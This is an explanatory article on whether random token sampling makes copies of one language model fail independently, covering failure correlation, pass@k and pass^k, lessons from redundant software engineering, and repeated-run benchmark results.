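# Whether sampling randomness makes copies of one language model fail independently

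## What it means for copies of one model to fail independently

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and then keeps fixed. An operator can load the same weights onto many machines and run many copies of the model at once. Two copies given the same task still often produce different text, because the software that runs the model picks each next word partly at random.

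Engineers have long duplicated parts to make systems safer. If two pumps each fail on one day in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both are out on only one day in ten thousand. Independence means that the failure of one pump doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Copies of a language model sample their words randomly, but they share the same weights, and so the same errors from training. The randomness may change how each copy words its answer without correcting the error, so the pump calculation may not apply to them.

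### How a model draws its words

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete.

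The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token to 87% and leaves the last under 2%, while raising it to 2 lowers the top token to 51% and raises the last to 19%. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes temperature as boosting likely tokens at the expense of unlikely ones, which is true only for temperatures below 1. Because division by zero is impossible, "temperature 0" by convention means taking the top-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. This removes all deliberate randomness, but small differences in a server's arithmetic can still make two runs produce different outputs.

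Developers have a reason to keep the random draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes bland and repetitive output to methods that always look for the most probable text. It proposes nucleus sampling, which draws only from the group of tokens that together hold most of the probability.

Computers usually draw tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so two copies with the same input, settings and seed would write the same answer if their hardware did the arithmetic identically. Ordinarily each run gets its own seed, which is what "fresh randomness" means.

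The random draw of a single token can determine a model's whole answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model who the current British head of state is. A model that reasons in writing may begin by stating the current year. If it draws "2021", it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it draws "2024", King Charles. The model computes every later score from text that already contains the year, so almost no uncertainty remains by the time it reaches the name. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token, and they expect most draws to change the wording but not the meaning. Two runs may therefore have hardly a sentence in common and still reach the same wrong answer, so varied wording is poor evidence that failures are independent.

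### Copies, runs, inputs and failures

A copy is one running instance of a model. A run is one complete attempt by one copy at one task. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this a "trial." The input is everything a run receives before it starts: the task and its exact wording, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any documents and tools, and the starting state of the files or databases the run will read or change.

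By this definition, a reworded question is a new input even if the task is the same. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that treating different concrete inputs as the same task hides variation in behaviour. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, likewise treats prompt wording and random sampling as separate sources of variation, because changing the format can alter a model's response even at temperature 0.

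Zhao uses the software engineering definition of failure, in which a system fails when it does not provide the required service under the specified conditions. Requirements differ between users, so one person may accept an email whose tone another would reject. A person or program must also judge each run. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, Anthropic separates the written record of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Judges also make mistakes. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all of a hundred trials at a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task, not an incapable agent. All copies share this kind of failure because the fault is in the test.

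If a model is run on one input x over and over, with fresh randomness each time, the share of runs that fail approaches the failure probability on that input, written p(x). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems on which a single attempt by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, passes the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The same weights therefore have a p(x) of 0.1, 0.83 and 0.995 on the three problems.

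A system's average failure rate, μ, is the average of p(x) over the inputs it receives, so it depends on the user as well as the model. Zhao points out that one person may repeatedly encounter the inputs that trigger a fault in a program, while another person using the same program rarely does.

### A known input and an unknown one

Two students study for a geography quiz from the same textbook, which lists a hundred capitals and gets ten of them wrong. For example, it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Both students memorize the whole list. They take the quiz in separate rooms, and each makes a random slip on one question in ten, from haste or a misread word. When the book has the capital wrong, a slip only replaces one wrong answer with another.

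Suppose the quiz has a single question, the same for both students. Given which question it is, the students fail independently. If it is about France, where the book is right, each student has a one in ten chance of failing, and learning that one failed does not change the other's chance. If it is about Australia, both are certain to fail, so learning that one failed does not change the other's chance in this case either.

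Now the examiner picks the question at random from the hundred, without telling the observer. Each student fails on an average of 19 questions in 100, which are the ten misprints and nine of the other ninety through slips. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on fewer than 4 questions in 100, but they fail together on about 11, nearly all of them misprints. Learning that one student failed now raises the chance that the other did from 19% to 57%, because it suggests that the examiner picked a misprint. The students haven't communicated, so this dependence comes entirely from the shared question and the shared book.

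Copies of a model share the same weights, but each run can draw its own random numbers. If the runs also cannot affect one another, their failures are, almost by construction, conditionally independent, meaning that once the input is fixed, one run's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Contact between runs can remove this independence. Anthropic gives the examples of files left over from an earlier trial and of several trials that fail because the same machine is short of memory.

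Independence across inputs is a much stronger condition. When copies share an input that is not known in advance, their failures are independent only if every input x has the same failure probability p(x), so that one copy's failure gives no evidence about which input they received. The more p(x) varies across inputs, the more the copies fail together, as measured by the failure correlation. The same copies, with the same randomness, can therefore easily fail independently on a known input but not on an unknown one.

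Conditional independence is also a weaker assurance than it sounds, because it can hold even when p(x) is 1 and every copy fails every time. With greedy decoding, if runs repeat exactly, p(x) is either 0 or 1 on every input, and the copies never differ. Zhao explains that reliability engineers attach probabilities even to deterministic programs, because nobody knows which inputs will come next. A sampled language model adds a second source of chance, the draw of tokens. When copies work on the same problem, each draws its own tokens, but the problem is drawn only once for all of them.

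If the examiner instead picked a separate question for each student, an observer who already knew how many misprints the book had could not use one student's failure to predict the other's. The same is true of copies that handle unrelated requests from unrelated customers. In practice, though, requests overlap: copies behind one product share a system prompt, they may consult the same faulty document, and a news event can lead thousands of people to ask the same question in one afternoon.

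### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure from Kulal and colleagues, use it for programming, where automatic tests can identify a working attempt. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, because they wanted a measure for work that has to go right every time.

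The two measures are equal when there is only one run. One minus pass@k is the average probability of joint failure, meaning that all k runs on one input fail.

Both definitions take the probability within each task first and then average across tasks, and reversing the order can change the result. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so passes three in a row with probability 0.75 cubed, about 42%. This calculation is right for a task on which the agent has that success rate, but it can be far off if 75% is an average over tasks with different success rates. For example, an agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^k and pass@k are both 75% for any number of trials k.

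A reader of such scores also needs to know what stayed the same between runs. In τ-bench, a second language model plays a simulated customer, and repeated trials share the task, the database and the customer's instructions. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so the deliberate randomness comes from the customer's messages. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) credits τ-bench with introducing pass^k but objects that the benchmark measures only consistency and leaves out altered inputs and faulty tools.

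### Who needs the answer

People who run a model several times and take the most common answer are assuming that its errors will vary from run to run. Voting removes occasional errors, but where the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra votes make the wrong result more certain. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which concerns systems where AI validators vote, traces this difficulty to an older hope in software engineering that separately written programs would rarely fail together. It argues that designers must measure diversity instead of assuming it.

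A retry after a failure uses the same input. A second attempt will probably work on the easiest of the three Codex problems, but the hardest takes two hundred attempts on average to solve. The person retrying seldom knows how hard the input is, but the first failure is evidence that it is hard, so the second attempt is more likely to fail than the average failure rate suggests. Retrying also requires a way to recognise success, such as the tests in Chen and colleagues' programming problems.

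When an operator runs many copies of a model, the dependence between their failures determines whether errors occur at a steady rate or all at once. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith say the model should be wary of acting on its own judgement partly because its errors can "be duplicated across conversations". Dependence matters just as much when copies work as a team. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines teams in which several copies of one model observe the same teammate. If all the observers misread that teammate in the same way, no observer is left to correct the mistake.

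Evaluators need the distinction to interpret their results. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), most researchers run an agent once per task and publish the fraction of successes. One run cannot show whether the agent always fails a task or fails it half the time. Repeated runs help, although some of the variation in agent tests comes from tools and timing rather than token sampling. Repeated runs are much less useful for predicting how the agent would do on tasks outside the test. Zhao cautions that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, and ten runs on each of 200 tasks produce 2,000 observations of only 200 inputs.

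## What probability theory says about runs that share an input

The arithmetic of the geography quiz works for any model and any set of inputs. It requires the probability p(x) of failure on each input x, the frequency of each input, and the assumption that runs on the same input fail independently.

### Joint failure

Suppose two runs receive the same input x. Each fails with probability p(x), and because each makes its own random draws, both fail with probability p(x)². If p(x) is 10%, the probability that both fail is 1%.

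An operator who does not know which input will arrive has to average over the possibilities. Write E[ ] for an average over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. One run then fails with probability E[p(x)], which is μ, and two runs on a shared input both fail with probability E[p(x)²]. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of p(x), which is the average squared distance between p(x) and μ:

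P(both fail) = E[p(x)²] = μ² + Var(p(x))

If the runs failed independently across inputs, they would fail together with probability μ². The extra term, Var(p(x)), is the covariance of the two failures. In the quiz, the average of the squares is 0.109 and the square of the average is 0.036, so the variance accounts for about two-thirds of the joint failures. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same covariance for AI agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

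A variance is never negative. Two runs of one model on a shared input therefore cannot fail together less often than independent runs would.

If p(x) is the probability that a run fails on input x, and μ is the average of p(x) across inputs, then k runs that share an input all fail with probability E[p(x)^k], which is at least μ^k. This is because p^k curves upward, so inputs with a high p(x) raise the average more than inputs with a low p(x) lower it. For example, if p(x) is 0 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, μ is 0.1. Three independent runs would all fail 0.1% of the time, but three runs that share an input all fail 0.4% of the time.

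### The part due to the input and the part due to sampling

Score a run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The variance of this score is μ(1−μ), whatever causes the failures. A standard identity, the law of total variance, divides it in two:

μ(1−μ) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1−p(x))]

The first term comes from differences between inputs. The second is the sampling noise. Since p(x)(1−p(x)) is the probability that a first run on x fails and a second run succeeds, the sampling noise is the share of cases in which this happens.

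In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and three-quarters of the requests are for the first task. The failure probability p(x) is then 0.8 for the first task and 0.2 for the second, and its mean μ is 0.65. The total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, of which 0.0675 comes from the difference between the tasks and 0.16 from sampling.

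The failure correlation ρ is Var(p(x)) divided by μ(1−μ), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs. Here it is about 0.30. It is 0 when every input has the same failure probability, and 1 when each input either always fails or never does. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses the same ratio for repeated runs of code-writing models.

The correlation ρ depends on both the model and the set of inputs. If every request were for the first task, ρ would fall from 0.30 to 0 without any change in the agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats the ratio as a function of both how much difficulty varies within a dataset and how consistent the agent is. A test that mixes trivial tasks with impossible ones will produce a high ρ for almost any model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* adds that the variance between problems counts as uncertainty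 only if the problems represent a larger population. If someone cares only about those exact problems, the only uncertainty left is sampling noise.

### Three systems that fail a tenth of the time

The three systems below all have μ = 0.1 and differ only in how their failures are spread over the inputs, so a test that ran each input once could not distinguish them.

| Failure probability on each input | ρ | Both of 2 runs fail | Second run fails after a first failure | All 5 runs fail | All 5 runs succeed |
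|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every input | 0 | 1% | 10% | 0.001% | 59% |
| 1 on 5% of inputs, 0.0526 on the rest | 0.47 | 5.3% | 53% | 5.0% | 72% |
| 1 on 10% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90% |

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) uses the top and bottom rows to describe a pair of emergency cooling pumps. In the bottom row, one environment in ten disables every pump of that type, so the second pump doesn't help. Littlewood expects real equipment to lie between the two extremes.

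In the middle row, almost all the joint failures come from the 5% of inputs on which every run fails. Going from two runs to five lowers the joint failure rate only from 5.3% to 5.0%, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 5%.

The correlation determines how often two runs fail together, but not how often three or more do. A fourth system fails with probability 0.526 on 19% of inputs and never on the rest. Its μ is 0.1 and its ρ 0.47, as in the middle row. Yet ten runs all fail only 0.03% of the time, compared with 5% in the middle row, because no input makes this system fail every time. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture how joint failure varies with the input, and worked with the whole distribution of failure probabilities instead.

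### Retries, backups and unanimous success

The probability that a second run fails after a first failure is the probability that both fail divided by the probability that the first does:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)] = μ + ρ(1−μ)

In the middle system, 5% of inputs always fail, and they account for half of all first failures. A retry therefore fails about 53% of the time, even though the average failure rate is 10%.

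*The Retry Tax* (2026) calculates the effect of this on retries. In its example, half of an agent's tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so a first attempt completes 50% of them. Nine-tenths of the remaining tasks are hard ones, and the second attempt fails on 82% of them all. A third attempt fails on 89% of those still left. Two attempts complete 59% of the tasks, whereas they would complete 75% if every task had a success probability of 0.5. The gap of 16 percentage points equals the variance of the success probabilities, 0.16. With at most two attempts per task, the agent averages 1.5 in both cases, so each completed task takes about 2.5 attempts in the mixed case and 2 in the uniform one.

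A backup run alongside the first copy has the same odds as a retry, since both depend on E[p(x)²]. The backup uses more compute because it runs even when the first copy succeeds.

Correlation has the opposite effect when every run must succeed. All k runs succeed with probability E[(1−p(x))^k], which is at least (1−μ)^k because of the same upward bend. All five runs succeed 59% of the time in the independent system and 90% in the fully correlated one. Both systems average half a failure per five runs, but correlation concentrates the failures on fewer inputs, so more inputs have none.

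For the same reason, when p(x) varies between tasks, calculating from the overall success rate underestimates pass^k and overestimates pass@k.

### Shared or separate inputs, deterministic or random copies

Whether two copies fail can depend on randomness in the copies, in which inputs arrive, or in both. For each case, the table gives the probability that both copies fail, assuming that separate inputs are drawn independently from the same population.

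| | Both copies get the same input | Each copy gets its own input |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic copies | μ | μ² |
| Random copies | E[p(x)²], between μ² and μ | μ² |

Two deterministic copies do the same thing with the same input, so if one fails, the other does too. For this reason, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that replicating a program gives no guarantee against its design faults. But if the copies receive independently drawn inputs, they fail independently, even though neither contains any randomness.

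Random copies, like deterministic ones, fail independently on separate inputs, so sampling does not change the right-hand column. When the copies share an input, sampling lowers joint failure from μ to E[p(x)²], for a given average failure rate. The reduction equals the sampling noise, E[p(x)(1−p(x))]. For the middle system of the three, joint failure drops from 10% to 5.3%. If p(x) is close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, the sampling noise is small, and random copies fail together almost as often as deterministic ones.

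Runs can also share only part of their input. Suppose each task has two wordings, one on which the model fails 20% of the time and one on which it never fails. Two runs that use the same randomly chosen wording fail together 2% of the time. If each run gets its own randomly chosen wording, they fail together 1% of the time, the same as independent runs that each fail 10% of the time. Varying the wording removes the correlation that comes from wording, but if some tasks are hard however they are phrased, the correlation that comes from task difficulty remains.

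Copies of a conventional program do not always fail together. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The system tolerated 82% of software failures, because many bugs appeared only in particular states of the operating system and programs, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. They also cite an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who retried failed programs with slightly altered inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

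The right-hand column also assumes that the observer knows μ. If the observer does not, one failure is evidence that the model is weak, which raises the expected chance of failure on a separate input. Littlewood derives this as a counterpart to the shared-input result. A component of unknown quality, tried in two independent environments, fails in both with probability equal to the average squared failure rate over the components it might have been. The copies do not affect each other, and the dependence disappears once the observer has measured μ precisely.

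### The same mathematics for computer programs

Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system takes the majority result.

The model starts with the population of all programs that teams might write. For each input x, p(x) is the share of that population that fails. If two programs are chosen independently, their failures are independent on any given input. Eckhardt and Lee proved that their failures are independent across inputs only if this share is constant, apart from inputs that never occur. For example, suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin then lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they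 were independent.

In this model, a finished program is deterministic. Chance affects only which program the team writes, so running that program again on the same input gives the same result. Copies of a language model are more like the pumps, which Littlewood takes from a 1987 hardware model by Hughes. The pumps share one design, but one may fail in a given environment while another keeps working. In language models, that variation comes from sampling tokens randomly.

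Programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, but two such programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence would predict. If one fails, the other fails with probability 0.64.

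When μ is very small, the retry formula reduces to roughly ρ. Two runs with μ = 0.001 and a correlation of only 0.1 both fail on about one input in 10,000, whereas independent runs would both fail on about one in a million. Hardware engineers use a similar quantity, the β-factor, for the chance that when one channel fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood cites estimates between 0.07 and 0.4, and doubts that the factor stays constant as components improve.

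The middle system illustrates one reason for that doubt. Suppose its developer fixes every occasional failure but leaves the 5% of inputs that always fail. The average failure rate halves, from 10% to 5%, and the correlation rises from 0.47 to 1. The probability that both of two runs fail drops only from 5.3% to 5%, whereas someone who assumed independence and squared the new failure rate would expect 0.25%.

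Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of majority voting for a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, in which no input made more than a tenth of the programs fail. Five versions reduced the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have allowed a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs in 1986 and rejected it.

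### Two different processes

Two runs from different processes, such as different models or the same model under different system prompts, can have different failure probabilities on the same input. Call them pA(x) and pB(x). If the runs are independent given the input, they fail together with probability

E[pA(x)pB(x)] = E[pA(x)]E[pB(x)] + Cov(pA(x), pB(x))

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's work by replacing the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. For example, if half of all requests concern law and half medicine, model A might fail on 20% of its legal runs and never on medical questions, while model B does the reverse. Each fails 10% of the time overall, but they never fail on the same request. If their failures were independent, they would fail together 1% of the time, and two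 copies of A would fail together 2% of the time. Copies of one model under the same instructions always have pA(x) = pB(x), so their covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, and they can never fail together less often than independence predicts.

A pair with negative covariance can still be worse than two copies of A. If B failed on 30% of legal runs and 90% of medical ones, it would still fail mostly where A is strong, but A and B would fail together on 3% of requests, more often than two copies of A would. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about development methods, where a partner that fails on different inputs may be so much less reliable that it makes the pair worse.

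They also doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in data from one experiment, but its errors had been planted, and the review calls the case contrived.

The formula also covers a model that checks another model's work, or its own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the builder a probability b(x) of introducing a type of flaw and the checker a probability t(x) of missing it. The flaw escapes with probability E[b(x)t(x)]. If both probabilities rise with the same underlying difficulty, their covariance cannot be negative, so flaws escape at least as often as they would if the two errors were independent.

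Runs that are independent given the input can still be dependent given only a rough measure of its difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) estimates how hard a task is from the share of other models that fail it, then checks whether two models fail together more often than that difficulty would explain. Two copies of one model generally would, even if they had never been in contact. Among tasks that other models fail equally often, some are harder than others for this model, and the same ones are harder for both copies.

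### Conditions for independence on a fixed input

All the formulas for copies of one model start from p(x)² as the probability that two runs both fail on input x. This holds only if the runs are independent given the input, which requires, among other things, fresh seeds. If two runs produce the same output because they share a seed, they both fail on x with probability p(x), and the correlation between their failures is 1 even if p(x) is the same for every input.

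Shared state can also break the assumption that runs on the same input fail independently. Suppose a server fault makes every run fail on one day in ten, and no run fails on other days. Averaged over days, every input has a p(x) of 0.1, as in the fully independent system. But two runs on the same day both fail 10% of the time, compared with 1% for runs on different days if the fault affects each day independently. Including the server's condition in the definition of the input restores conditional independence, provided that the condition is set before the runs start and stays fixed until they finish.

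*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) treats all such influences at once by averaging over a hidden factor that contains everything the runs have in common. This approach rests on de Finetti's theorem that any infinite sequence of outcomes whose order carries no information behaves as though a hidden factor were first drawn at random and each outcome were then drawn independently given that factor. The correlation formula stays the same, except that the hidden factor replaces the input. It then measures the effect of everything the runs share, so a high value need not be due to the inputs.

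Communication between copies can raise or lower the chance that they all fail. A copy that passes on a wrong answer makes the others more likely to fail. Copies that divide the work can all fail less often than independent copies would. If a task has two plausible approaches and only one works, two copies that choose independently at random both fail a quarter of the time, while two copies that agree to try one each never both fail. A retry that includes the error message from the first attempt also counts as communication. *The Retry Tax* excludes such feedback from its calculation, along with any drift in success probability between attempts, because either could change the relationship between variance and cost.

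Measures of repeated success depend on the same conditions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models the steps of AI agents, lists independent and identically distributed trials among its assumptions for pass@k and pass^k. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, runs each task eight times and calculates pass^k from the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. That share is an accurate description of the eight attempts however they were produced. *Bank-World* specifies that it can be read as the probability that k new attempts would all succeed only if the attempts are independent and identically distributed given the task and a fixed configuration.

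## Measurements from running the same task many times

Running a model many times on the same input gives an estimate of its failure probability p(x). If p(x) were the same for every task, failures would be spread across tasks at random, and with enough runs per task, hardly any task would fail every time. Several research groups have published such repeated runs, and in all of them far more tasks fail every time than would be expected if all tasks were equally difficult, though the size of the effect varies widely.

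### Twenty runs of each office task

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built Thinkingbox-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a hotel booking, refunding an order or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks with a simulated customer or employee, consults a policy document and uses tools to change records in a database. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and the run fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message.

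Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for 10,140 runs per model. Each run started from the same restored database in its own isolated session, so nothing carried over between runs. The agents generally ran at temperature 1, and a second model played the user at temperature 0.3. The user's opening request was the same in every run of a task, but later replies could differ, so the sampling noise includes some variation in what the user wrote.

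GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.28% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of failing all 20 runs of a task would have been 0.5372^20, or about 4 in a million, and we would expect to see one such task in about 500 repetitions of the whole benchmark. GPT-5.2 failed all 20 runs on 77 tasks. It passed all 20 on another 44, where equal difficulty predicts about 0.0001 of a task. It had both passes and failures on the remaining 386 tasks, so the random draw affected the outcome on about three-quarters of the benchmark.

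Two models with similar averages can differ greatly in how consistently they pass or fail the same task. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.31% of its runs and Kimi-K3 passed 57.37%. Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks and failed all 20 on 147, while Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on only 68 tasks and failed all 20 on 31. The published pass^20 is 46.89% for Astra and 17.60% for Kimi-K3 (the formula used tends to put these values slightly above the share of tasks passed 20 times). Kimi-K3 has the higher pass@20, at 93.89% compared with 71.01% for Astra. Astra is the better choice for work that must go right every time, and Kimi-K3 is better for someone who can recognise a success and is willing to retry.

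Most of the tasks that Astra and Claude Opus 5 never passed can be solved, so impossible or broken tasks don't explain why all 20 copies of either model failed them. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it passed at least 116 of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed. By the same argument, it passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed.

### Calculating the failure correlation

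Li and colleagues do not report the failure correlation ρ, but their standard errors contain enough information to calculate it. The standard error describes how far the average pass rate would move if the benchmark had drawn a different set of tasks of the same kind. Squaring it and multiplying by the number of tasks gives the variance of the observed pass rates. For Claude Opus 5, with a standard error of 1.91 percentage points, this is

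0.0191² × 507 = 0.185

This figure is slightly larger than Var(p(x)), because 20 runs measure each task's pass rate imperfectly. According to the paper's appendix on uncertainty, the excess is one-twentieth of the sampling noise:

0.185 = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1−p(x))] / 20

The two unknowns also have to add up to the total variance, μ(1−μ). Opus 5 passes 66.50% of its runs, so the total is 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.2228. Solving the two equations together gives

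Var(p(x)) = (20 × 0.185 − 0.2228) / 19 = 0.183

and ρ = 0.183 / 0.2228 = 0.82. In other words, about 82% of the variance in whether Opus 5 succeeds comes from which task it receives, and about 18% from everything that differs between runs of one task.

The last two columns of the table are calculations of this kind. The other columns are published results.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks failed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | ρ | Second run fails after a first failure |
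|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 147 | 231 | 0.85 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 106 | 241 | 0.82 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 45 | 128 | 0.57 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 77 | 44 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 31 | 68 | 0.47 | 70% |

The paper gives no standard error for GPT-5.2, so its ρ comes from the width of its confidence interval. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by a different method from the standard errors, redrawing the 507 tasks at random and keeping each task's 20 outcomes together. As a check on the other four models, ρ calculated from the intervals is 0.85 for Astra, 0.81 for Opus 5, 0.55 for GPT-5.4 and 0.48 for Kimi-K3, all within about 0.02 of the values in the table.

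Counting the tasks with unanimous outcomes provides another check on ρ. Opus 5 had mixed results on only 160 tasks. Sampling noise would be greatest if Opus 5 were equally unpredictable on all of them, and even then ρ would be 0.64. By the same reasoning, Astra's ρ is at least 0.72.

Among the 14 models that Li and colleagues report standard errors for and did not train themselves, the estimates range from 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.85 for Astra. The same program graded all 14 on the same tasks, so most of this spread must come from the models and how each interacts with the tasks.

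Training can change ρ. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful runs, to train two of the models on other tasks from the same environment. Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate across runs rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and its ρ rose from 0.47 to 0.58. Qwen3.5-9B's pass rate rose from 5.65% to 13.33%, and its ρ rose from 0.31 to 0.52. The training set left out tasks that the model almost always or almost never passed, so training may have made the model more reliable on tasks it sometimes passed while helping less on tasks where every run fails.

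### Code, physics software and simulated votes

Other experiments asked for a single response instead of a conversation. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with five runs per problem at temperature 0.3. LeetCode's judge tested each program. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744.

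The study turns these values into a limit on what repetition can achieve. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of a benchmark score is

(Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1−p(x))] / R) / N

More runs shrink only the second term. However many runs are added, the variance falls by at most a factor of 1/ρ, which the study calls the variance ceiling. The median ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by 14%. The interval would narrow by 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the model that varied most between runs.

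Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent produces an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, the study could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on its leaderboard.

*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) reports a similar result for particle physics software. It asked models to write the input files and structured records that collider simulation programs need, and graded the output with a program that always gives the same verdict on the same file. Ten models each attempted 28 tasks five times. Of the 280 model-task pairs, 231 (82.5%) had the same result in all five runs. Each model's best and worst runs differed by at most three tasks passed. All ten models ran on a local workstation, so these results do not cover the benchmark's commercial models.

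Repeated runs agreed most often in simulated elections. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), two models predicted how real survey respondents had voted in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each model received a short profile of each person, including age, education and ideology, and named one of the two main candidates. It made five predictions per person at temperature 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same prediction all five times for 99.3% to 99.6% of respondents, depending on the election. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, did so for 84% to 90%.

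Claude's predictions were wrong for about 15% of respondents in the 2020 survey. Its five predictions differed for only 0.4% of respondents, so at least 97% of its wrong predictions must have been wrong in all five runs. Taking the majority of five predictions therefore changed almost nothing, and it did not significantly reduce either model's largest error for any racial or ethnic group.

A wrong prediction here need not mean faulty reasoning, because people with identical profiles vote differently. A model that always named the more likely candidate would be wrong about the same people every time and could still be the best possible predictor. But Claude's answers were just as uniform when it had very little information. Qi and colleagues gave it only one fact about a voter (race, gender or education) and asked 20 times. For each group, it named the same candidate every time. The repeated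 answers reflected the model's fixed choice for each group and did not show how divided the group was.

### Questions and phone calls with more variation

Sampling has a larger effect on some multi-step tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports running models up to 64 times on questions from two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require web search, calculation and other tools, and FRAMES asks questions that require combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, ρ was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. On the easiest level, GPT-5's ρ was 0.774.

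On 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o with web search but less consistent. GPT-5 answered correctly in 77% of runs and had a ρ of 0.496, while GPT-4o answered correctly in 64% and had a ρ of 0.735. Whether a more accurate model is also more consistent than its predecessor therefore depends on the questions.

The number of runs affects these estimates. GPT-4o's ρ on the easiest GAIA level was estimated at 0.65 with two runs per question and settled at 0.56 with 64. The study's formula uses the variance of the observed pass rates without subtracting the sampling noise in them. The resulting error is trivial with 64 runs but inflates ρ with only two, so the Thinkingbox calculation explicitly subtracts the noise.

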